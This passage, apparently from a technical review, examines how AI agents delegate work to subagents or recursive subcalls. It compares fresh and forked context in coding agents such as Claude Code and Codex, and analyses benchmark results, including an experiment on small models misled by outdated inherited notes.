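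|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 | +5.9 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main driver of RLM performance and that most of the gain comes from processing the text with code. Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score rises from 20.0 when it reads the prompt directly to 53.8 with code alone, and only to 59.8 when subcalls are added. They also suggest that a strong model such as GPT-5 may not need subcalls. This is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues found that subcalls helped GPT-5 on every task but hurt Qwen3-Coder on two. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so the differences there in whether subcalls help or hurt may be due to chance.

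OOLONG is the only task where subcalls helped in all six comparisons, which fits the idea that they matter when a task requires reading every line for its meaning. But GPT-5's gain was 20.0 points in Zhang and colleagues' runs and only 2.5 in those of Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, mostly because the Apple runs without subcalls scored 50.5 instead of 36.0. Grading may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues required an exact match, except for numbers, where near misses earned partial credit. Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. Until this difference is explained, the 20-point gain is weak evidence for the bounded-node claim. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion had seemed to help GPT-5 most.

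Their other argument, that the alternative without subcalls beats an RLM with them, is weaker than it looks. It compares eight runs of the alternative with one run of the RLM, which takes about the same waiting time but far more computation. By their definition, all the runs left in the pool give the same answer, so the confidence score can change the result only when answers tie for the lead. Most of the gain would then come from voting, which a program with subcalls can also do. When both versions get eight runs, subcalls help Qwen3-Coder on all three tasks.

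An RLM's advantage over the plain model also depends on prompt length and the kind of task. Alizadeh and colleagues found that an RLM often did worse than the plain model on prompts shorter than 131,000 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently did better from about 16,000 tokens up. Alizadeh and colleagues, who tested more kinds of text, found that recursion helped more with code and structured data than with questions about documents or past conversations, where the evidence is spread throughout the text and searching finds less of it.

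### Who did the splitting

Hugh decides for himself how to split his question, but the RLM root models had sample runs in their system prompts. On OOLONG, GPT-5 chose better first splits and scored higher with these samples, even when they were unrelated to the task.

The improvement was largest on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent subproblems. Zhang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and a separate implementation of the RLM. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

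| Setup | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, depth 1, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The hints describe a complete method in which the root must not do any mathematics itself. The root first sends the entire problem to one sub-model, which lists the subproblems and their dependencies, copies their wording exactly, and solves none of them. The root then sends out every subproblem that is ready. Each child sub-model reads only its own question and the checked answers it depends on, never the whole problem. The root checks each answer before using it, for example by asking another sub-model, and assembles the result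 by looking up stored values.

The solving stage has the strictest isolation in the paper. It resembles the factored decomposition that Anthropic's researchers tested, except that the call that combines the answers isn't supposed to reason about them. The 15-point gain from the hints is therefore good evidence that a model can work through a long argument in small separate steps once somebody has provided the split, but poor evidence that it can find the split itself. Zhang and colleagues wrote the procedure, and the benchmark's problems were already divided into parts, so the planning sub-model mostly had to recognise the divisions. It had to read everything to do that, which makes it the largest node in the solution.

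Without hints, the RLM gained overall but did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in maths and computer science. Its gains in chess and logic may come more from code than from subcalls. The hints include an instruction to stop writing solvers, brute-force searches or game trees, which suggests that roots without hints wrote them. A depth-0 run would settle whether code or subcalls produced the gains, but Zhang and colleagues report none for this benchmark. In maths, GPT-5.2 alone scored 37.0 with the hints, higher than the RLM's 32.0, so the advice on how to split the problem may have helped more than the separate contexts.

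Training can replace some of the help. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks as an RLM, saved 2,250 runs, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of them. Each training example pairs everything the root had in its context on one turn with what it wrote next. That meets Ought's condition that a record contain all the information the worker relied on, although the context could reach 100,000 characters, which would take a person more than an hour to read. The researchers trained only the root's behaviour because they considered answering a subcall ordinary work for a language model. They dropped runs that scored zero, but not runs that reached a good answer through a bad step. The trained model improved on all four benchmarks, including from 24.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG and from 2.0 to 14.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. Because the runs were selected by outcome, this training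 gives no assurance that a person would approve of the steps.

### Fresh roots that keep the question

An RLM gives its children short contexts, but the root's own history keeps growing, and a mistake on an early turn stays in view on every later one. Mitra and Ulukus (2026), in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, replace the single root with a sequence of new ones. Each runs the same model and works in the same way, with a Python session and the option of calling sub-models. Root *r* produces

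*o_r ~ f(q, c, s_r; T)*,

where *q* is the original problem, *c* the original text, *T* the tools and *s_r* the notes left by earlier roots. The output *o_r* is either a final answer or a handover to the next root.

Chaining root models in this way is almost exactly the procedure that Ought called iteration, in which each worker sees the full task and the previous worker's notes. Each new root can always access the problem and the text, but not the conversation in which its predecessor worked. A sub-model called through `llm_query`, by contrast, may never receive the original problem.

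The notes include a handover message, in which the root records what it did and concluded, gives a short working summary called the blackboard, and names one next step. Roots also write longer files, such as a table with one row for each event in a transcript, and later roots correct and extend them. The program also saves every earlier conversation. A new root may open one if the notes are incomplete or contradictory, much as a child in the fetching run of the hospital example could look up a passage.

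Leaving out the conversation doesn't keep out earlier conclusions, because the recommended contents of the blackboard begin with the current best answer. Mitra and Ulukus hope that a new root will check a written claim, whereas the root that wrote it would simply have continued from it. They don't test this directly. They compare the chain with a single GPT-5-mini call rather than an ordinary RLM, and they report no test that matches the amount of computation. The chain's accuracy was 92% against the single call's 87% on RULER, whose tasks mostly involve finding information, and 38% against 14% on OOLONG-real, which requires combining many details from long transcripts. On average over four benchmarks, the chain used 2.6 roots and cost about two and a half times as much, so the improvement could come from extra computation as easily as from fresh contexts.

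Each root in the chain also read a lot, about 38,000 tokens on average, compared with 48,800 for the single call. The whole chain averaged 98,800 tokens per task. Mitra and Ulukus acknowledge that a later root may ignore good notes, or keep a bad definition that the first root wrote into its table. Their instructions make the second problem more likely, because they tell every later root to preserve the structure of the existing files and to explain why it failed before replacing it.

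## Coding agents that offer both fresh and forked subagents

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it finishes a task. Two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let the model hand part of a task to a subagent, a child with its own tools. Both offer two context rules, so the subagent can start fresh, much like the children in the isolated run of the hospital contract, or as a fork, like those in the inheriting run.

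### What a child starts with in Claude Code

A fresh subagent in Claude Code works from a task message from the parent, plus some standing materials. The table follows Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

| Starting material | Fresh subagent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | None, only the parent's task message | All of it |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Its own, plus details such as the working directory | The parent's |
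| Project instruction files | Yes, by default | Yes, with the conversation |
| State of the code repository | A snapshot taken when the subagent starts | Whatever the parent has seen |
| Skills (reusable written procedures) | Those that its definition preloads | Those the parent has already used |
| Tools | Most of the parent's, unless its definition restricts them | Exactly the parent's |
| Model | The parent's, unless someone chooses another | The parent's |

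Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, are the most isolated in the program because they skip the project instructions and the repository snapshot. Anthropic omits these for speed and cost, not independence. A fork receives the parent's full context, but its own tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation and only its final result goes back, so the parent gets back about as little as in HCH.

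A fresh subagent can still read a lot after it starts. Claude Code condenses a subagent's history when its context fills up, and the smallest window a user can set for this in the subagent's definition is 100,000 tokens. At Ought's reading speed, that is five hours of text. The parent can also message a finished subagent, which then resumes with its full history. This resembles Strong HCH, but without the time limit.

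The defaults have moved towards forking. A user can start a fork with a command, and a setting called fork mode also lets the model start one. Anthropic turned fork mode on by default for terminal sessions in version 2.1.232 and for other sessions in version 2.1.302. The later change came between late August and mid-November 2026, judging by the versions that the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* used for its checks.

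The handbook warns that this can prevent an independent review, because Claude may give the checking to a copy of the conversation that produced the work. It recommends naming a particular reviewer with an @-mention, which guarantees that the named subagent runs. However, Claude still writes the reviewer's prompt, and if it believes its own fix is correct, it may write "confirm that the fix works", a hint that the leakage test would not detect.

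### What a child starts with in Codex

In mid-2026, Codex subagents inherited from their parent by default. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation page *Subagents* states that they inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can touch. They also inherit any option that their own definition leaves blank, such as the model or the tool servers. OpenAI does not mention there whether they inherit the parent's conversation.

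*Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, an independent write-up by Vaughan (2026), describes a parameter called `fork_turns` that the parent sets when it starts a child. With "all", the default, the child gets the parent's full history. With "none", it gets only the instructions for its role and its task. A third setting passes on only the most recent turns, and *Multi-Agent Architecture*, another independent write-up, by sugarforever, gives an example with the last five.

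The partial setting may be a poor compromise for a subagent that checks the parent's work. The parent's recent turns probably contain its conclusions, while the files that led to them are further back, so the child would see the conclusions without the evidence.

Codex rejects a call that gives a child the full history but changes its type, model or reasoning effort from the parent's. A specialist, such as a security reviewer running on a different model, therefore needs "none" or the partial history setting. Claude Code's forks also keep the parent's model. This makes forks less suited to checking work, because they share the parent's model and history, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong models gain most from a checker of a different family.

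Inherited text can also be wrong for a subagent. In *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, OpenAI developer jif-oai explained that a forked child could inherit the startup guidance meant for its parent and so see "stale or conflicting developer guidance". Because root agents and subagents have different jobs, the change adds separate guidance for each role and puts the right version into each new context. The note doesn't measure how much harm the old arrangement did.

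In June 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, and by default those subagents could not start their own. Claude can delegate without being asked, and its subagents can nest three layers deep, although a fork can't start another fork.

### Why a fork can be cheap

According to Anthropic, a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context. The fork has the same system prompt and tool definitions as its parent and continues the same conversation, so its first request can reuse the parent's prefix cache.

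Whether a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent depends on how much of the parent's conversation the child needs and how many requests it makes. Suppose the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, the child needs 30,000 of them, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A model processes its whole context on every request, so each of the fork's requests costs as much as 10,000 uncached tokens. If a fresh subagent reads its 30,000 tokens at once, they cost the full price the first time and the equivalent of 3,000 tokens on each later request. Ignoring the new text that both add, the fork is cheaper for up to three requests and more expensive from the fourth. A coding subagent that reads files, edits them and runs tests will usually need more than three. If the child needs all 100,000 tokens, the fork is cheaper however many requests it makes.

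### Cognition's case for the full record

The more serious argument for inheritance is about quality. Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, made this argument in June 2025 in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In his example, one subagent builds the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The background looks like Super Mario Bros., and the bird neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. The parent then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding.

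Copying the original request into both prompts helps, but the bird and the background can still clash in visual style because neither subagent sees what the other is doing. Yan attributes this to the implicit decisions that actions carry. An agent that draws a pipe has chosen a palette, a scale and a level of detail without writing them down, and a child that sees only messages can't recover those choices. He concluded that agents should share full records of their work, and that the safest default is one agent working through the task in a single thread.

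This is a stronger objection to isolation than that prompts are sometimes vague, because a parent can write a better prompt only if it can identify what is missing. Suppose a parent has been storing prices in cents and asks a fresh child to write the function that prints invoices. The parent could mention cents in the prompt, but it may not identify the unit as a choice that needs stating. Factored decomposition has the same weakness wherever a task depends on unstated choices, as in Ought's small example of miles and kilometres.

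Forking addresses only part of Yan's argument. Two forks that start together share the parent's context up to that point but not each other's later work, so if the parent hasn't chosen between cents and dollars, they may choose differently. Running the forks in sequence helps only partly, because the second inherits the first one's final report but not its tool calls, which would show how it worked. Strictly applied, Yan's principles favour a single thread over any parallel children, whether forked or fresh.

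### Anthropic's case for separate contexts

In the same month, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%.

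That figure is weak evidence that isolation itself helps. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Most of the benefit may come from several subagents being able to read far more than one agent can. The comparison didn't include subagents that inherited the lead agent's context.

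Anthropic's engineers also ran into Yan's problem: when the lead agent gave short instructions, subagents misunderstood them or repeated one another's searches. The engineers' remedy was to have the lead agent write a fuller task description, with an objective, an output format and clear boundaries, rather than pass on a copy of the conversation. The same remedy would follow from HCH. The engineers also said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit for multi-agent systems.

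The two positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at that time usually only answered questions and wrote no code, and he saw a benefit in keeping their investigations out of the main agent's history. The disagreement is mostly about subagents that make changes. Subagents that only read files can work in separate contexts and still give compatible answers, because reading doesn't involve decisions that the others have to match, but several subagents writing separately can easily produce parts that don't fit together.

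The usual argument for subagents doesn't favor fresh or forked ones, either. A companion page to OpenAI's documentation, also titled *Subagents*, warns of "context pollution", in which test logs and exploration notes bury the requirements and decisions in the main conversation. Anthropic likewise recommends subagents for work that produces a lot of output. Both companies are describing a benefit to the parent, which a fork provides as well as a fresh subagent does because only its result comes back. The case for starting fresh therefore depends on benefits to the child, which may judge better without the parent's conclusions or concentrate better without the clutter in the parent's context.

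By November 2026, Anthropic's advice had moved some way towards Yan's. Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context, and using a fork when any other subagent would need too much background. Some Codex users have gone in the opposite direction. In *Detached Subagent Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026), Vaughan describes community tools that start each subagent as a separate process with its own context window. He finds the built-in forks good for parallel exploration but poor when the parent has to keep its context small or the child has to keep running after the parent's session ends.

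### Fresh contexts with shared files

Parent and child coding agents also share a disk. By default, a Claude Code subagent starts in the same working directory as the main conversation, so it can open anything the parent has written there, including a half-finished fix or a file of notes. Its repository snapshot can also reveal the parent's conclusions. If the snapshot lists a recent commit called "Fix login race condition", a fresh reviewer sees the parent's diagnosis before it reads any code.

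A user can give a subagent its own copy of the repository, called a worktree, which keeps its edits separate from the parent's. The snapshot in a worktree still lists recent commits. Subagents can also have a memory folder that persists across conversations, and Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines of the folder's main file into the subagent's prompt. A reviewer with such a folder may begin with the decisions of its earlier runs.

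To run the leakage test here, the tester would edit a file that the child's prompt doesn't mention, such as the parent's notes. A log like the one in the fetching run would narrow down the cause, though it would have to include files that shell commands read.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* describes a design that is isolated in one respect and shared in another. The paper, by researchers at the consulting firm PwC, uses "harness" to mean the tools, file access and control loop around a model. Unlike a depth-1 child in a Recursive Language Model, each child is a complete agent that can read, write and search files, run commands, search the web and start its own children, down to a default depth of three.

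The parent starts children through ordinary tool calls when there are up to five pieces of work. For more, it writes a Python script that runs one child per piece in parallel, which avoids the limit on tool calls in one turn and allows thousands of children. The parent doesn't see the children's reasoning. It gets the script's printed output and collects the results from a file that all the children write to.

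The researchers call each child's workspace isolated, but a child that starts late can presumably open the shared file and read its siblings' answers. If 40 children each label a batch of questions and a few read the file first, one early mistake in interpreting the categories may spread. The researchers report no test for this.

They also describe what a child reads in two ways. The design limits a child to its own entry and some excerpts, but in discussing cost they say that the largest recurring expense is each child "re-reading the shared document context", and that all children share a common prefix that a server can cache. A child that reads the whole document isn't a small node, whatever its prompt assigns to it.

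### What the harness result supports

The PwC researchers tested the design on 199 questions from the synthetic part of OOLONG. The documents ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

| System | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one call | GPT-5 | 59.22 |
| Recursive Language Model | GPT-5 | 64.38 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 71.75 |
| Recursive agent harness | GPT-5 | 81.36 |
| Recursive agent harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.77 |

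The researchers credit the gain of 9.61 points over Codex to the harness, because the model was the same. That is fair, but harnesses differ in many ways, including their prompts, tools and control loops. The researchers took the first three scores from another paper and didn't run their own harness with subagents switched off. They also didn't vary the depth or the number of entries per child. The result supports the harness as a whole but can't show how much the subagents contributed.

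The scores by document length further weaken the evidence for small steps. The GPT-5 version averaged about 93% over the seven length groups up to 64,000 tokens and about 66% over the six longer groups. GPT-5 can read any of the shorter documents in one call, so answering correctly on those doesn't require many small nodes. The researchers write that both versions' scores at 4 million tokens beat Codex's overall score of 71.75%, but the GPT-5 version scored 66.7% at that length. Each group has only 14 to 16 questions. The researchers give no Codex scores by length, so Codex's score may have dropped just as much on long documents.

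It is also unclear how often the children did the work. The researchers report that the parent wrote a script to start subagents for every question, but they list failures in which the parent answered without starting any, mostly on longer documents. A count of the runs in which children read the entries would settle this, and the bounded-node claim depends on the answer.

### Letting the compiler decide

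Claude Code and the PwC harness give a child tools and rely on it to stay on task. *LACUNA* uses a stricter mechanism, in which the model answers each request by writing Scala code and the compiler checks that code before any of it runs. If the code uses a name that isn't available at that point in the program, the compiler rejects all of it and returns the error to the model for another try.

This check keeps an agent call away from its caller's variables if a designer wraps the call in a function. For the hospital contract, that function might look like this:

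```
def freeToLeave(excerpt: String): Boolean =
  agent(s"Can the customer leave after two years without a fee? $excerpt")
```

The first line is the function's signature, which states its input and output. Here the only input is the excerpt, and the output is a `Boolean`, so the child can return only true or false, not a discussion of the whole contract. The root question in this example is also a yes/no question, so a child that somehow knew the answer could still return it.

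The signature protects only the calls that a designer wraps in this way. By default, LACUNA leans towards inheritance, and a nested call gets more context than its parent did. Its prompt includes the surrounding source code and the names and types of the variables in scope, including any the parent's code has introduced so far. The EPFL researchers who built LACUNA regard this as a strength because each smaller problem comes with a record of how the larger one led to it. Yan makes the same argument about conversations. The researchers also ran their customer-service test in a single session where everything from earlier turns stayed in scope, so even a narrow signature would probably leave earlier values accessible.

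Scala can close the shared-file channel too. Under capture checking, an experimental feature, code can open a file only if it holds a value that grants file access, so a designer can deny file access by keeping that value out of the child's scope. The guarantee also needs the compiler's safe mode, which blocks external programs and other ways around the checks. Researchers have also studied inheritance as a security boundary, because an attacker who takes control of a child can use whatever the child inherited.

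None of this shows that a narrower scope gives better answers. On the customer-service test, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the benchmark's standard agent solved 90.0% with the same model and ordinary tool calls. The gap is due at least as much to the difficulty of writing valid Scala as to any context rule. The main experiments don't compare wrapped calls with unwrapped ones.

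## An experiment on children that inherit outdated conclusions

None of the coding-agent tests described so far kept the child the same and changed only what it inherited. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) ran such a test with small models in *The Delegation Danger Band*, asking what happens when a fork inherits a conclusion that its parent has already dropped. For example, a parent might conclude that a bug is in the login code, later find that it is in the database, and then start a fork whose context contains both diagnoses.

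The experiment measures context leakage, the influence of the parent's other material on a child's answer, almost directly. The child's prompt always holds enough evidence to answer the question, and only the notes around that evidence change, so any difference in accuracy comes from the notes.

### One question under three policies

In one kind of task, the model reads a list of purchases and picks the category with the highest total. In the paper's example, the Groceries purchases are $40 and $30, and the Dining purchases are $50, $25 and $40. The totals are $70 for Groceries and $115 for Dining, so the answer is Dining. But Groceries was ahead when the list had reached only the first Dining purchase, and a parent that wrote a note at that point would have recorded the wrong leader.

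| Policy | What the child reads | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| RESET | The evidence | The five purchases |
| SELECTIVE | The evidence and a useful earlier conclusion | The purchases and "Dining leads" |
| FULL | The evidence, the useful conclusion and *d* copies of the outdated one | The purchases, "Dining leads" and *d* copies of "Groceries is highest" |

RESET represents a fresh subagent, FULL represents a fork, and SELECTIVE represents a curated handoff, in which someone has picked out what the child needs. The number of outdated copies, *d*, doubles from 1 to 32. The main experiment has no real parent, because the researchers wrote the notes from templates.

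The child chooses from four options, one of which is always the outdated answer. The program shows the options in every rotation and averages the results, so a model that favours the first option gains nothing. The net effect of inheritance is

*Δ(d) = accuracy(FULL with d copies) − accuracy(RESET)*.

A child that ignored its notes would score zero on this measure whatever the value of *d*.

Hu and Ramachandran accepted a kind of task only if every model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.40 and 0.90 on it without notes, and if the useful note helped the small models. Two kinds passed, adding up and counting. In a rejected task about exceeding a budget, the 8B model chose a planted wrong answer in all 80 trials without a note, while the models got almost everything right with a useful one. A child that can't do a task has no accuracy to lose, so the rule makes the measurement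 cleaner. But it also selects tasks in which reading a note is much easier than working out the answer, which is when a model is most likely to rely on the note.

### Results by model size

The models are five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and all are small by current standards. The third and fourth columns below show each model's accuracy without notes plus the published effects.

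| Model | Fresh | With useful note | With useful note and 32 outdated copies | Net effect, *Δ(32)* | Picks outdated answer at 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 51% |
| 4B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 | +0.15 | 3% |
| 8B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | +0.13 | 2% |
| 14B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 0% |

Only the 1.7B model did significantly worse as a fork than as a fresh child. Inheritance still helped this model by 0.24 with one outdated copy, but the net effect turned negative at eight copies. The 4B and 8B models kept their gains even at 128 copies.

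The zero for the 0.6B model comes from two effects that cancel. The useful note raised its accuracy by about 0.30 and the outdated copies lowered it by about the same amount, so its answers changed a great deal while its score stayed the same. Comparing only the accuracy of forks and fresh children would wrongly suggest that nothing had leaked. The leakage test avoids this mistake by comparing the answers themselves.

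The larger models, however, answered better with the notes. Without notes, the 4B model picked the outdated answer 17% of the time, through ordinary mistakes in adding or counting. With notes, it did so 3% of the time, even though the outdated answer now appeared 32 times in its context.

Hu and Ramachandran call the harmful range of sizes a "danger band". The weakest model has little accuracy to lose, the strongest resist the outdated notes, and the one in between can do the task but follows the notes over its own work. The evidence for a band, rather than one unlucky model, is mixed. The −0.19 is an average of −0.38 on adding up and 0.00 on counting. To test whether the harm depends only on how hard a model finds a task, the researchers varied the difficulty of the counting task in eight steps and compared models at similar fresh accuracy. At about 0.86, inheritance lowered the 1.7B model's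 accuracy by 0.09 and raised the 4B model's by 0.14. At about 0.70, it lowered the 1.7B model's by 0.12 and raised the 8B model's by 0.27. So something other than skill at the task explains the difference between the models.

The band did not reappear in Meta's Llama models. In the counting test, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was among those harmed, and the 3B model lost only 0.03, at one difficulty level. The 8B model was safe at counting but lost 0.14 on a harder version of adding up. This looks more like a threshold that moves with the task than a band, so a designer can't use these results to determine how large a model must be for forking to be safe.

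Averaged over the four Qwen3 models up to 8B, accuracy was 0.715 for fresh children, 0.737 for full inheritance with 32 outdated copies and 0.948 for the curated handoff. With the 14B model included, the averages would be about 0.73, 0.79 and 0.96. Including it widens the lead of full inheritance over fresh children, but the curated handoff is the most accurate in both cases.

### What the useful note shows about isolation

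The useful note raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model. A designer who gives children only the evidence gives up that gain, which is large compared with the 3.8 points lost by using separate contexts in Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

The note in this experiment states the answer to the child's question. A parent that has already found that Dining leads has little reason to call a child except to check that result, and a child that copies the note doesn't check it. In ordinary delegation, the parent has other information, such as the fact that it stored prices in cents, and the child must use it to answer a new question. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of sharing that kind of information, which could be larger or smaller.

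The gain also doesn't require a fork, because a parent can write "I think Dining leads" in the child's prompt, as Hugh could in a question to one of his copies. A SELECTIVE child reads only the evidence and that sentence, so it is still an isolated subcall and a small node. The result is a much stronger argument for including what the parent knows in the prompt than for copying everything the parent has read.

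The fresh column is the most informative for the bounded-node claim, because a fresh child does the adding or counting itself. The 8B model gets 85% of the answers right this way. With a note that states the answer, it gets nearly 100% right, and the extra correct answers come from the note.

### Outdated notes with nothing to contradict them

In another test, Hu and Ramachandran removed the useful note and left the evidence with 32 outdated copies. They ran it on the four models up to 8B.

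| Model | Fresh | Evidence and outdated notes only | Follows the outdated note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.22 | 69% |
| 1.7B | 0.64 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 8B | 0.84 | 0.06 | 94% |

Every model scored far lower than it did as a fresh child, and the larger models' scores fell the most. The 8B model scored 0.06, where random guessing would score 0.25, although the figures it needed were in its prompt. Hu and Ramachandran conclude that the larger models had earlier rejected the outdated note by comparing it with the useful one, not by redoing the calculation. This seems right, since a model that checked each note against the purchases should also have rejected the outdated note when it was the only one. It is unclear how the larger models choose the right note when both are present.

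The result also allows a rough estimate of leakage in bits. The 8B model picked the outdated answer about 15% of the time without notes and 94% of the time with only outdated notes. If a child is equally likely to be in either situation, the leakage is at least 0.53 bits. That happens to match the invented contract example, in which an unseen clause reversed the child's answer.

This version of the test is closer than the main one to a common use of forks, reviewing the parent's work. A parent that hasn't noticed its own mistake passes it on to the fork, perhaps restated many times, with nothing that contradicts it. For these small models, at least, the test gives a strong reason to start a reviewer with a fresh context. But it used only the highest number of copies, so it doesn't show whether a single mention would have the same effect.

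### Length, order and wording

To test whether a longer context was harmful regardless of its content, the researchers replaced the outdated copies with other text of the same length, using the 1.7B model and 40 questions. With 32 notes that contained no conclusion, the child scored 0.33 higher than a fresh one, presumably because the useful note was still there. With 32 repetitions of the correct answer it scored 0.36 higher, and with the outdated copies 0.15 lower. So the harm came from the outdated conclusions in the notes. When the researchers reworded each copy of the outdated note, the child scored 0.11 lower, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.24 to +0.03. Exact repetition may therefore account for some of the harm. The control is also weak evidence about the effect of length in real forks, because 32 short notes are much shorter than a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

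Allowing the 1.7B model to reason before it answered did not help. Its loss was 0.17 with reasoning and 0.15 without.

The order of the notes mattered more. The outdated copies normally came last in the prompt. When the researchers moved them to the start, the 1.7B model's loss of 0.15 became a gain of 0.14, and when they split the copies between the start and the end, the net effect was −0.03. This is a serious problem for reading the results as a study of forks, because a conversation copied in order puts the parent's correction after the conclusion it replaces, which is the harmless arrangement. Hu and Ramachandran reply that their setup models a parent that passes on its latest working notes instead of its full history. That fits an outdated notes file or memory store better than a fork in Claude Code.

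### Notes written by a real parent

Templated notes might be unusually persuasive or unusually easy to spot, so Hu and Ramachandran also had a parent write the notes. For 60 of the adding-up questions, they first showed the parent every purchase except the largest one in the winning category. In the example, leaving out the $50 purchase lowers Dining to $65, so Groceries leads with $70. The parent wrote a note of running totals, received the missing purchase, and wrote a corrected note. A child running the same model then inherited both notes, with the first repeated up to 32 times.

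The 1.7B model lost 0.17 with a single copy of its parent's outdated note and 0.43 with 32 copies. At 32 copies, the net effects for the other three models were small and not significant (−0.02 for 0.6B, −0.06 for 4B and +0.02 for 8B). The larger models therefore did not show the gains they had with templated notes.

This is partly because parents often failed to produce the intended pair of notes. The 0.6B parent reached the outdated conclusion and then corrected it in only 5% of cases, the 1.7B parent in half, and the two larger parents in more than 80%. In the remaining cases, the child may have inherited no correct note. In the cases where the parent did both, the 4B and 8B children gained 0.13 and 0.14. The paper says that restricting the analysis to these cases increases the estimated harm to the 1.7B model, but its figures show the loss shrinking from 0.43 to 0.26, on 30 questions.

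The content of the notes mattered here too. When the parent passed on a brief note without restating the totals, inheritance had no net effect on any model. Notes that show their working look more authoritative, and a long session leaves many of them behind. In this test, though, a program still pasted the notes into a prompt. Nobody has run it inside a product, with tool calls, files and a conversation in its natural order.

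### Two real question sets

The researchers also put 100 questions from each of two other sets into the same format: HotpotQA, which Anthropic's researchers had also used, and MuSiQue, whose questions also need several facts. The evidence was a set of passages containing everything needed to answer the question, and the outdated note presented a wrong answer as the conclusion of an earlier step. Unlike the note about Groceries, these notes had never been true.

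Full inheritance didn't significantly harm any model on either set. On HotpotQA, even the 1.7B model followed the wrong note in only 6% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran suggest this is because the answer can be read off a passage, so there is no hard step for the note to replace. On MuSiQue, models followed the note more often, 60% of the time at 0.6B and 27% at 8B, but the small ones scored so low without notes that their scores could not fall much further. The 8B figure is much higher than the 2% in the main experiment, which suggests that the larger models' resistance to wrong notes doesn't carry over fully to harder material.

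The curated handoff still beat full inheritance, by 0.104 on MuSiQue and 0.068 on HotpotQA, though these were smaller leads than the 0.211 on the adding and counting tasks. The useful note originally ran to several lines and overwhelmed the one-line wrong note, so the researchers cut it to a single conclusion to make the comparison fair. A fork may therefore be less affected by its parent's older views when the parent explains its current view fully.

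### A curator that already knows the answer

The curated handoff scored well partly because the experiment's own code chose what to pass on, always giving the child the right conclusion and never the outdated one. Hu and Ramachandran therefore describe the 0.948 as an upper bound. A real parent has to identify which of its conclusions are still good, and if it could do that reliably, it would rarely pass on outdated ones.

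The experiment also included a rule that avoids curating by starting a fresh child if the model's accuracy without notes is below 0.74 and using full inheritance otherwise. This rule raised average accuracy on the synthetic tasks from 0.737 to 0.785, but it lowered accuracy by 0.054 on MuSiQue and made no real difference on HotpotQA. Rules learned from data did no better on held-out tasks.

*The Agent Board* (2026) shows how a real curator can fail. It compared agents that resumed a software migration from their full history with agents that resumed from a note they had written themselves. At three increasing lengths of history, the agents with full history succeeded in 20, 19 and 20 of 20 runs, while those with their own notes succeeded in 20, 15 and 1. The notes tended to leave out a fact that had been easy to work out from the history but was impossible to recover later. When the note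 stated the facts the next agent needed, it matched the full history at every length and used about 650 tokens, compared with 8,308 for the longest history. The task was synthetic and needed only four short facts, so it might be harder to list what a note must contain for open-ended work.

### Evidence from larger models

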